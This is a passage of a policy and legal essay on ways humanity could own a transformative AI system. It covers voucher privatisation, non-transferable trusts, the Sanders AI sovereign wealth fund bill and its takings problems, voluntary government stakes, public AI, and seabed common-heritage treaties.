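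People who sold their vouchers early got a poor price. Vouchers traded for less than $10 in the first half of 1993 and more than $20 by early November, after President Yeltsin had defeated the parliament. Boycko and colleagues calculated that the auctions valued the whole of Russian industry at about $5 billion, roughly the value of one large American company. They attributed the low valuation mainly to a fear that managers, workers and the government would take most of the profits before outside shareholders got any.

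Resale also let rich investors build up large holdings. ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees, offered 30% of its shares at auction, and seven investors bought 28% of the company. Boycko and colleagues welcomed such purchases because a large shareholder has a reason to check on the managers. A company with eight billion equal shareholders would lack this advantage of resale.

Insider ownership, more than resale, left ordinary Russians with so little control. Russia's privatisation programme let a company's managers and workers buy 51% of its shares cheaply before the public auction, and more than three-quarters of companies chose this option. In two small surveys that Boycko and colleagues report, insiders owned an average of 61% and 70%. Managers then gathered the workers' votes to protect their own jobs.

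Pooling the vouchers didn't give the public much influence either. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of privatised companies, because they paid auction prices while insiders bought at a discount. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that the funds had relatively little effect on how companies were run.

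Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) concludes that it tends to produce massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has good ways to prevent it. Delaware's courts are much better at preventing it than Russia's were, so an AI company's new shareholders would be safer from outright theft, but they could still be outvoted. If the company had a founders' share like Anthropic's, eight billion shareholders couldn't win a general vote even if they all agreed.

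People don't always sell, however. In *Participation in Voucher Privatization*, a survey of Czechs who took part in a similar programme, 52.7% of participants had sold none of their shares. Participants had paid about $35 to join, which probably discouraged people who wanted only quick cash. A free global issue would not discourage such people, and many recipients would be poorer than the Russians were.

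For someone who lives on $2 a day, $61 is a month's income, and selling the share could be sensible. If 30% of the world's people sold at that price, buyers would get 15% of the company for about $150 billion. If the company later rose to $100 trillion, those shares would be worth $15 trillion, and the sellers would get none of the gain. The price might also fall well below $61 if more than two billion people tried to sell at once.

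### Shares that nobody can sell

The company could prevent this by issuing shares that their owners can't sell. Congress took this approach in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating corporations and giving each eligible person then alive 100 shares. The ban on sales was due to end in 1991, but Congress extended it unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Congress also let shareholders vote to issue stock to people born after 1971, who originally could get shares only by inheritance or gift.

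For eight billion people, it would be simpler to give one large block of shares to a trustee. Each person would have an equal claim on the dividends from birth until death, but couldn't sell that claim or leave it to anyone. The trustee would divide each dividend by the number of people alive, so the company wouldn't need to issue a new share for every baby. The trustee could also set money aside for people who had no identity documents or lived under sanctions, and pay them when possible.

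| | Ordinary shares | Non-transferable claims through a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who needs money now | Can sell | Has to wait for dividends |
| People born later | Depend on inheritance or new shares | Join automatically |
| Large investors | Can buy people out | Cannot buy the block |
| Votes | Each holder votes, and most don't | The trustee can vote the whole block |

A ban on sales would hurt some people. A mother who needs $61 for medicine today may reasonably prefer that to a larger sum in ten years. A ten-year ban would be a compromise, but it would let people sell just as the system was becoming powerful. The better compromise is probably to ban sales permanently and pay dividends early, even if existing shareholders have to accept lower dividends for a while.

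The trust would also need a better legal basis than ordinary trust law. In 1986 an English court struck down a trust for the 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because so large a class made it unworkable. That trust let the trustees choose whom to help, so paying everyone equally would avoid some of the difficulty. But trustees who must pay everyone equally would ordinarily need a complete list of beneficiaries, and nobody has a list of all living people. A charitable trust doesn't need one, but equal payments to everyone, rich or poor, probably aren't a charitable purpose. A legislature could solve this by creating the trust by statute, as Congress did with the Alaskan corporations.

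Whoever votes the shares would have enormous power. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai recalled being offered an early investment in Anthropic through a vehicle whose manager held the voting rights. He noted that some vehicles instead pass votes through to the investors. A trustee for humanity could do the same by asking people how to vote and casting the whole block in proportion to their answers. Every share would then be voted, but if only 0.1% of people answered, about four million who agreed with each other could direct most of the block.

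If people didn't vote directly, someone else would have to appoint the trustee and be able to remove it. Governments are the obvious candidates, because most already keep registers of their residents and have ways to pay them. The trustee would then answer to governments, including some that their own people can't remove.

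## Holding shares through a national government

If governments are likely to appoint the trustee anyway, one of them could hold the shares itself. A state is a legal person, can accept gifts and has a treasury to cover the expenses. The board's declaration would therefore be more likely to take effect if it named a state as the recipient. If the company signed the system over to the United States, the government accepted it and the shareholders approved, title would pass, although about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States.

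Most proposals would leave the system with the company and put some of the company's shares in a public wealth fund, a state-run fund that holds assets for a country's people. These funds are a good test of the claim that Premise 5 starts from, that states hold property for their own people, because some of the funds' supporters appeal to humanity as a whole.

### Why oil was easier

Alaska created its fund 50 years ago with oil revenue. Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of his 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the fund at more than $89 billion. Nearly every resident gets a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* values Norway's oil fund at more than $2 trillion. That is roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, though the government spends part of the return through its budget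 and pays no dividends to individuals.

Both governments owned the oil before any company pumped it. Alaska had chosen the land around Prudhoe Bay as part of the federal land grant it received at statehood, and Norway had claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963, six years before the first big discovery. Companies had to accept the government's terms to drill, so the money in both funds is essentially payment for public property.

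An AI company's shares already belong to someone. A government can buy them, accept them as a gift or take them by law, but it can't charge for something it never owned. Sanders answers that AI companies are exploiting humanity's accumulated knowledge, a public resource more valuable than oil, but no government has title to that knowledge. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also thinks AI companies are too different from oil producers for the comparison to work.

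Norway's fund is also a poor model for control. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's votes, so it shares income without trying to run the companies it invests in. The public's claim to that kind of income can also be insecure. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend from the state's fund roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the rest, because the legislature has to appropriate the money like any other spending.

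### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill covers any company with receipts of more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Chip companies such as Nvidia and developers such as OpenAI would all owe the tax and pay it in newly issued shares.

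The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Journal of Tax Law by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. A technology company can go years without a taxable profit while its shares become enormously valuable, so the government may not collect income tax from it until much later. The government can collect a tax in shares immediately, and the shares give the public votes. Avi-Yonah notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the economist Dean Baker had earlier made a similar suggestion, to replace the corporate income tax with government shareholdings.

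Sanders calls his tax a "one-time 50 percent tax". The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of a company's shares immediately after the company has paid, so a company with 100 shares must issue another 100. The phrase could also mean a tax equal to half of the existing shares, but then the company would issue only 50 new shares, and the public would get 50 out of 150, or a third.

| New shares on top of 100 old ones | The public's part of the company | What an investor with 10 old shares has left |
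|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 60% | 4% |

The bill uses the 60% figure to calculate the penalty for a company that underpays.

The tax is in effect a recurring one, because whenever the company later issues shares to investors or employees, it has to give the fund the same number. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $1.1 trillion, and the fund's half has grown by $50 billion. The new investors hold $100 billion in shares, so the older private shareholders have lost $50 billion. In effect, half of every dollar the company raises goes to the fund at the older shareholders' expense. AI developers depend heavily on new capital, so this rule would give them a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares.

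Companies that do more than AI would have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days, so that the public received shares only in the AI business. This is hardly realistic for Google or Microsoft. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982, and its telephone networks were probably easier to divide than an AI model that runs inside a search engine.

### Who would vote the public's shares

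A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. One seat would go to a representative of labour, one to someone with experience of AI, and others to experts in fund management, privacy and public safety. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been weakening such protections against removal since 2020.

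The commission would use its votes to put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, it would probably win most contested elections, because some private shareholders never vote. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them if doing so costs shareholders money, and it overrides the balancing duty of directors in a public benefit corporation. A representative at Anthropic could therefore put American workers ahead of the company's stated purpose of benefiting humanity, and nobody could challenge the decision on that ground.

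The bill would also weaken the bodies that already protect such purposes. It requires each company to issue the new shares in proportion to every existing class. Read literally, this would make Anthropic issue a second Class T share, giving the government as many votes as the Long-Term Benefit Trust in electing the trust's four directors. OpenAI's foundation would have to share its power to appoint directors in the same way. The foundation's stake would also fall from 26% to 13%. At OpenAI's June valuation, that would transfer about $111 billion from a charity for all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

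Another provision seems to work against Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. A commission that owned half of every leading developer would be well placed to make them all pause together, but the bill forbids it to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. Agreeing on when to release new models could easily fall under that ban.

### Where the 5% would come from

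Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less the fund's costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 per American. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 342 million Americans. But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate the money, so nobody would have a right to the $1,000, just as Alaskans have no right to their full dividend.

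The fund would also need cash. It would receive $350 billion a year from its shares only if the companies distributed $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares. Under the bill, no payout may require a sale, which protects the public's votes but doesn't raise cash.

If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years and 18% in twenty. The remaining shares would keep their total value if prices rose by about 5.3% a year, but the fund would still lose the votes attached to the shares it sold. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence, and could also collect dividends or support government borrowing. The fund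 could keep its influence through a few years of sales, but not if it relied on sales for a permanent income.

### Whether the tax is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property only for public use and with just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the bill would take property without compensation. Shares are private property, and taking half of someone's property is still a taking. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking even though the cable box at issue occupied only a small part of a roof.

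Somin argues that calling the measure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise Congress could take a house by imposing a tax payable in rights over the land. He also stresses that Sanders wants control over the companies as well as their money.

Defenders of the bill rely on *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells, or the cash value if the state preferred. Maryland's oyster beds were running out in the 1920s, and the state wanted the shells because young oysters grow best on them. A packing company objected that the requirement was a taking. The Court reasoned that Maryland could have taxed the packers 10% of the shells' value in money, and that the shells were only "ordinary articles of commerce", so paying in shells left the packers no worse off. Bearer-Friend and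 Polcz argue that the same reasoning applies to shares in a company.

They add that issuing new shares dilutes the value of existing ones but doesn't confiscate them. This is true, but an investor whose stake falls from a tenth of the company to a twentieth is unlikely to be reassured. They also draw on Kades (2002), in *Drawing the Line Between Taxes and Takings*, for the law of special assessments, which are charges on landowners for public works that benefit them, such as a new drain. Courts uphold these charges unless they are flagrantly arbitrary. The comparison seems strained, because an AI company that gives up half its equity gets no comparable benefit in return.

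*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a later case about raisins, is a bigger problem. To keep prices up, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% one year and 30% the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them. The Supreme Court held that the programme took their property. E&E News' *Raisin ruling seen as lifeline for endangered species* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, but "Raisins are not like oysters". Growers owned their raisins because they had produced them.

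The Sanders bill declares in its findings that AI is "a public resource", but that wouldn't give AI the same legal status as Maryland's oysters. The state's ownership of its oysters was established law, and Congress can't acquire a company's property just by declaring that it was public all along.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected a lawsuit and discussed how courts tell a tax from a taking. A charge looks more like a taking if it falls on one owner instead of a broad group, if it requires particular property, or if the proceeds go to a particular purpose instead of the general budget. Sanders's tax applies to a whole class of companies, which counts in its favour, but it requires a specific kind of property and puts it into a dedicated fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered the requirement for specific property the most serious issue and asked whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable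 and easy to turn into money.

Ordinary shares in a listed company are arguably fungible, but a second Class T share in Anthropic is not, because nobody can buy one and its only value is the power to choose directors. Unlike Maryland's law, the bill also offers no option to pay in cash. A court would therefore probably agree with Somin about the bill as written.

A smaller tax would stand a better chance. If Congress required 5% of a listed company's non-voting shares and let the company pay the same value in cash, the oyster case would be a close precedent. The public would gain no control over the company, however. This tax might also be a "direct" tax, which Congress has to divide among the states by population. Two states with equal populations would then owe equal amounts even if all the AI companies were in one of them.

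### What compensation would cost

The government can take the shares openly if it pays for them. Just compensation normally means market value, which for a $7 trillion fund is more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would owe $315 billion a year in interest. The 5% payout would bring in $350 billion, leaving $35 billion, or about $100 for each American instead of $1,000.

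Courts generally value property as of the date of the taking, so the public would keep the whole gain if AI became transformative and the shares it had bought rose tenfold. But taxpayers would bear the loss if prices collapsed. Sanders's office stresses that the companies would bear that loss under his bill.

Full nationalisation would cost roughly twice as much, about $14 trillion for the same group of companies, and would give the government complete control. Congress would almost certainly have to authorise it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952) that he had no power to do so on his own. Bostrom's preference for private shareholders over state ownership also relies on the right to compensation.

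### Voluntary stakes

A company can avoid the dispute by giving shares away. In July 2026 OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). One idea was to put shares in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American.

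OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), although it has endorsed the general idea of national wealth funds that hold stakes in AI.

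Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, counts nearly 50 such deals by the Trump administration, totaling more than $30 billion and including a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In May the government also announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum computing companies, which Avi-Yonah thinks had more to do with control than profit.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary stakes a form of corruption, in which AI companies pay the president to hold off regulation. They expect the shares to carry no votes and point out that this administration or the next could cancel a private contract without asking the public. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* also raises the possibility that Altman wants government contracts or Trump's friendship. He may want those things and still believe the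 public should share in AI's profits.

It is hard to be sure that such an offer is voluntary, since the government had delayed one of OpenAI's models only days earlier. In the raisin case, the court also held that the government can't make growers give up their property without compensation as a condition of selling their raisins, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). If officials demanded shares in return for permission to release a model, the company might have a good claim, but it would be unlikely to sue if it needed the government's goodwill.

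### After the midterms

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

Democrats also disagree about government stakes in general. Harder reports that Jennifer Granholm, President Biden's energy secretary, is open to "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security reasons. Representative Sean Casten calls buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous", because he can't see how a future president could sell the Intel shares without crashing their price. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) describes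 progressives who are already planning how to use such stakes, with the 2028 election in mind. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public shareholding.

Trump was still interested in government stakes in AI companies at the start of November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026). By early December, no leading AI developer appears to have given the government any shares. The public's main claim on these companies is still ordinary taxation.

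### The government as owner and regulator

The government that owned the shares would also decide which AI models are safe to release. Suppose a new model would add $200 billion to a company's value, but government experts want another year of safety tests. A government with half of the shares would lose $100 billion on paper by waiting, and one with 5% would lose $10 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the same point about smaller stakes, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion and gives Washington a reason to help the company grow.

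The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes their profits at 21%, an arrangement Baker compared to a partnership. A 5% stake would add modestly to this existing conflict of interest, while a 50% stake would make it far larger. Yearly payments to voters might matter more than the value of the government's shares. If every voter received $1,000 a year from AI companies, they would all have a personal reason to oppose a slowdown.

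Avi-Yonah also expects political pressure in the other direction. If AI did serious harm, voters might blame the government for not using its shares to prevent it. He thinks this could deter politicians from investing at all, though it might also make them more careful owners.

A government that runs a country's AI companies could also abuse them. It already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, and a transformative AI system could help it to spy on opponents or replace officials who refuse illegal orders. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want someone like Trump to control the AI industry, which is a good question to ask about any law that will outlast the people who pass it. Somin prefers to restrict dangerous uses of AI and leave the companies in private hands.

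Avi-Yonah draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the bill's main attraction is regulation, but that it doesn't go far enough because it lacks a golden share that would give the government a veto. He suggests that AI may need something like the public utility regulation of the New Deal era, when officials set prices and supervised companies closely. A golden share carries no right to profits, so the government could block a dangerous release without losing money, but the share would also bring the public no income.

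### A model that the public builds

A government could also build its own AI system. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for this, which they call "public AI". Governments would pay for models, run them as a public service and answer to voters for how the models behave. Private companies would still operate, but they would compete with a system that doesn't need to make a profit.

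A state that developed the system itself would avoid most of the legal problems. It would own the weights from the start, so there would be no shareholders to compensate and no board whose authority anyone could dispute. Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion weights, which anyone in the world can download.

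Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, however, and catching up would be expensive. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion are comparable to a year of American defence spending. A public model that stayed a year or two behind could still be very useful to schools, courts and hospitals, but it wouldn't give anyone a share in the leading companies' profits or a vote on what they release. If a government built the world's most powerful system, it would have the same opportunities to abuse it as a government that had nationalised one.

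### Whether a nation can stand for humanity

The Sanders bill's findings state that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill would give all of the $350 billion a year to "the American people". If building AI on humanity's knowledge is a reason to share the proceeds equally, Americans are due about $15 billion of that, because they are 4.2% of the world's people.

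| Source of the money | Yearly payout | Per American, if only Americans receive it | Per person, if everyone on Earth receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sanders fund, with shares free of charge | $350 billion | $1,020 | $43 |
| The same fund after interest on the purchase price | $35 billion | $100 | $4 |
| 5% of OpenAI, paying out 5% of its value | $2.1 billion | $6 | $0.26 |

The farmer in Malawi would find $43 worth having, while an extra $1,000 would make a modest difference to most American households. Spreading the money over the whole world would probably do far more good. But a senator would struggle to defend that policy, since each constituent would lose about 96% of the payment.

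Other countries can't easily copy the bill. A tax paid in shares works only for a government with authority over the companies, and the most valuable AI companies are American. Malawi has no AI developer to tax and little money to buy shares. The bill would also reduce some foreigners' stakes, because it dilutes every shareholder. Norway's fund owns shares in large American technology companies, and half of those companies' AI business would pass from Norwegians and other investors to the US Treasury.

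American law doesn't prevent Congress from setting aside part of the fund for people abroad or giving a foreign representative a seat on the commission. If Congress gave 1% of the payout to the rest of the world, each person outside the US would get about 45 cents a year. A larger commitment would have to survive every election, and rival governments would still have no reason to accept the US government as guardian of a system that could decide the balance of power.

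The first half of premise 5 is therefore right about existing public wealth funds and the ones American politicians have proposed. A legislature could name all of humanity as a fund's beneficiary, but a later legislature could reverse that. Most of the people who lost their payments would have no vote in that country, and they would probably have no case in its courts.

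## Treaties that vest property in humankind

A treaty could let many governments jointly hold property for humanity, so that no country would have to trust a rival to hold it. States have already agreed to a legally binding statement much like the board's declaration. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, all rights in the minerals of the deep seabed "are vested in mankind as a whole".

The deep seabed is the main example of the common heritage of mankind, the rule of international law that certain areas and their resources belong to no state and must be managed for all people. The law professor Christopher Mirasola writes in *Common Heritage as Public Trust* that the principle is usually traced to a 1967 speech by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN. Pardo feared that existing law wouldn't protect newly independent countries, and he wanted income from seabed mining to go to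 poor ones. The UN General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made it treaty law in 1982.

### What the Convention gives mankind

The key provisions are in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, where "the Area" means the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person to claim part of it and appoints the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf.

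Nobody may sell the resources while they lie on the seabed, but an authorised miner may sell the minerals it brings up. The same distinction would suit AI quite well. Humanity could own a model that nobody was allowed to sell, while customers owned the text or designs they made with it.

Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and the Authority to share the income equitably. Article 153 puts the Authority in charge of all mining in the Area. The Authority can mine through its own company, the Enterprise, or contract with member states and companies they sponsor.

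On paper, the Convention settles who holds title, who has control and who gets the benefit. It also limits who has standing to sue. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal in Hamburg, hears cases between states, the Authority, the Enterprise and mining contractors, so the farmer in Malawi can't bring one.

Only governments represent mankind in the International Seabed Authority. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has as much voting power there as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A Council of 36 members makes most of the working decisions, and some of its seats go to the countries that consume, export or invest most in the minerals.

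A board that declared its AI system to be the property of humanity couldn't make that true by transferring the system to the International Seabed Authority, because the Authority has no power to run a data centre on humanity's behalf. Article 157 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea limits it to the powers the Convention expressly gives it and whatever else it needs to exercise them in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

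### The Enterprise before and after 1994

The Enterprise, the most ambitious part of the plan, would be humanity's own mining company, so that humanity could earn the profits from a mine and not just a fee from someone else's. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

The United States supported the common heritage principle, including some sharing of the income, under President Nixon. Under President Reagan it voted against the finished Convention, objecting to the production limits, the financial burdens and the influence of developing countries. Most other developed countries also declined to ratify at first. A 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules to gain their support.

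| Subject | The 1982 rules | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to help the Enterprise obtain the technology it needed | The duty is gone |
| Money | States had to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine, interest-free, and guarantee the rest | States have no duty to fund it |
| Production | A formula based on world nickel consumption limited output | The limit is gone |
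| Reserved sites | The Enterprise could develop them independently | The company that proposed the site has first refusal on a joint venture |
| Council votes | Large majorities of the whole Council decided most important matters | Three members of a four-state group, such as the main consumers, can block most decisions |

The 1994 agreement did not change Article 137, so mankind kept its title to the minerals. But the agreement removed most of mankind's means of earning anything from them.

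The agreement succeeded diplomatically. By 2024, Mirasola counted 165 of the UN's 193 member states as parties to the Convention, including nearly all the developed countries that had stayed out, though not the United States. But the Enterprise has never mined anything. According to the International Seabed Authority (2026), the Enterprise has an interim director-general whose tasks include assessing technology, studying possible joint ventures and finding out how many trained workers are available.

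### What mankind has received so far

Mankind has received no income from seabed mining because commercial mining hasn't begun (Eco-Business, *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*). The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001, and contractors must train people from developing countries. That training is a benefit, but it reaches few people.

The Authority also appears to have no agreed formula for dividing any future income. The Council must recommend one by consensus, so any of its 36 members can block it with a formal objection, and the Assembly must then approve it. The money would normally go to governments, not to individuals.

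The sums may also be small. If miners sold $5 billion of metal a year and paid the Authority 6% of that, it would collect $300 million, or less than 4 cents for each person alive. A transformative AI system could produce far more income, so the delay is a stronger argument against a similar treaty for AI. Pardo gave his speech 59 years ago, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to finish the rules needed for commercial mining, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

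### Mining permits from Washington

The Convention's most serious test now comes from the United States, which never joined it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which would let it mine in international waters without the Authority's permission. The company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

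The disagreement is partly about what "belongs to mankind" means. *Governing the Seabed* (1982), an article in the San Diego Law Review, quotes Elliot Richardson, the US ambassador to the Convention's negotiations. He said in 1979 that some 130 countries took common heritage to mean that "the resources belong to the world", so nobody could touch them without an international agreement. The American law treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The United States claims no ownership of the seabed but maintains that its companies may take what they find there.

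If the company gets its permit and brings up nodules, the mineral lumps on the ocean floor, American courts would probably treat the company as their owner. Article 137 bars the Convention's parties from recognising rights acquired outside the system. Japan is a party, so a smelter there might have trouble buying the nodules. Oceanographic Magazine reports that many people consider mining outside the system illegal under international law.

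The company also remains in the Authority's system through its subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources, which holds an exploration contract. The Council extended that contract in July while the Authority was investigating whether contractors had broken the rules. Governments stressed that the renewal was "not a sign of approval". On July 18 the Seabed Disputes Chamber had issued a provisional order in a case about that investigation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The contractor had tried to stop the investigation and failed.

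According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), members unanimously backed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area and discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. An opinion could discourage buyers and investors, but it wouldn't bind the United States.

Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups have also gone to an American court, suing the federal agency that certified the company's exploration application. They argue that the agency withheld documents that the 1980 law requires it to publish. The groups rely on the public's right to information under American law, not on mankind's title to the nodules.

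### The Moon and the high seas

States have been even less willing to apply the principle to the Moon. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promised to create rules once mining became feasible. Mirasola counts 18 parties, none with a significant independent space programme. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that recognise a company's ownership of what it extracts in space.

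A 2023 treaty on the high seas has done better, perhaps because it requires less of states. It entered into force in January 2026 and covers, among other things, marine genetic resources, such as an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe that a drug company might want to copy. The treaty lists the common heritage of humankind among its principles and bars states from claiming sovereignty over these resources in the high seas. But it doesn't vest them in humanity or create a body to own them.

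Under the treaty, researchers must report what they collect, and governments must ensure that samples and genetic sequences go into accessible collections and databases. Developed countries that join also pay into a fund. Each initially owes an extra amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. The parties can later replace this with another arrangement, such as a percentage of sales. The rules also cover later use of samples collected before the treaty took effect, unless a country opts out.

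A genetic sequence is more like model weights than a lump of manganese is. Copying it costs almost nothing, and most of its commercial value comes from what a company does with it. For that kind of resource, governments settled for access and a modest payment, and left the companies' patents alone.

### Common heritage as a public trust

Mirasola thinks states have argued for too long about redistribution and bureaucracy. He proposes modeling common heritage on the public trust, an American doctrine under which a state government holds certain natural resources for its people. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront. The legislature later repealed the grant, and in 1892 the US Supreme Court upheld the repeal because a government can't give up all control of such a resource.

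The doctrine could address a weakness of public wealth funds, which a later legislature can redirect. A trustee government can't simply sell the property or forget whom it is for. Mirasola would have states settle four matters for each resource:

1. What property is in the trust, and why people should share it
2. Who benefits, and whether that includes future generations
3. Who the trustee is, and what it must do
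4. How the beneficiaries can complain if the trustee fails

For the second and third, he finds it hard at present to imagine beneficiaries other than all of humanity, represented politically by states. The trustee could be an international organisation or something much simpler, such as a registry of who may use what.

The trustee's duties could take three forms. The strictest bans any use or sale of the property. The most common in American cases requires any use or sale to be consistent with the trust. Active stewardship falls between the two, and California's Supreme Court required it in a 1983 case about Mono Lake. Los Angeles had held permits to divert the lake's streams since 1940, but the court ruled that the state had a "duty of continuing supervision" and could reconsider the permits. This standard seems the best fit for AI, because a model that was safe to release last year may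 become dangerous when someone finds a new use for it.

The purpose of the trust matters as much as the trustee's duties. Mirasola sees the conflict at the Seabed Authority as partly between people who want to open the seabed to use and people who want to protect it. An AI trust would have the same problem. Trustees who cared most about access might publish the weights, while those who cared most about future generations might lock them away, and both could say they were serving humanity.

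The comparison with a public trust is weakest on enforcement. In some American states, citizens can sue a government that neglects a public trust, which is one of the doctrine's main attractions. No international court lets citizens do the same for the seabed. Mirasola suggests that states could create a tribunal for space mining, but he doubts that the major space powers would accept it and expects states to negotiate instead. Without a tribunal, the trustee's duties would be better defined, but humanity would still have no way to enforce them.

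### What happens to the existing owner

The Convention could vest the seabed in mankind without taking it from anyone, because nobody owned it. An AI company owns its chips and trade secrets, and investors paid for them. A treaty can't transfer these by itself. The company's home government would have to seize them, and in the United States it would owe the owners compensation. Buying Anthropic alone, at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before it listed its shares, would cost more than 400 times the UN's regular annual budget of roughly $3.5 billion.

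Location makes an AI treaty harder still. The seabed lies outside every country, so the Authority could begin work without the United States. But the leading AI companies and many of their data centres are inside the United States, so a treaty it rejected would give humanity title to very little of value. Delay would also matter more for AI, because a model can lose most of its value in a year or two, while seabed nodules grow by only a few millimetres in a million years.

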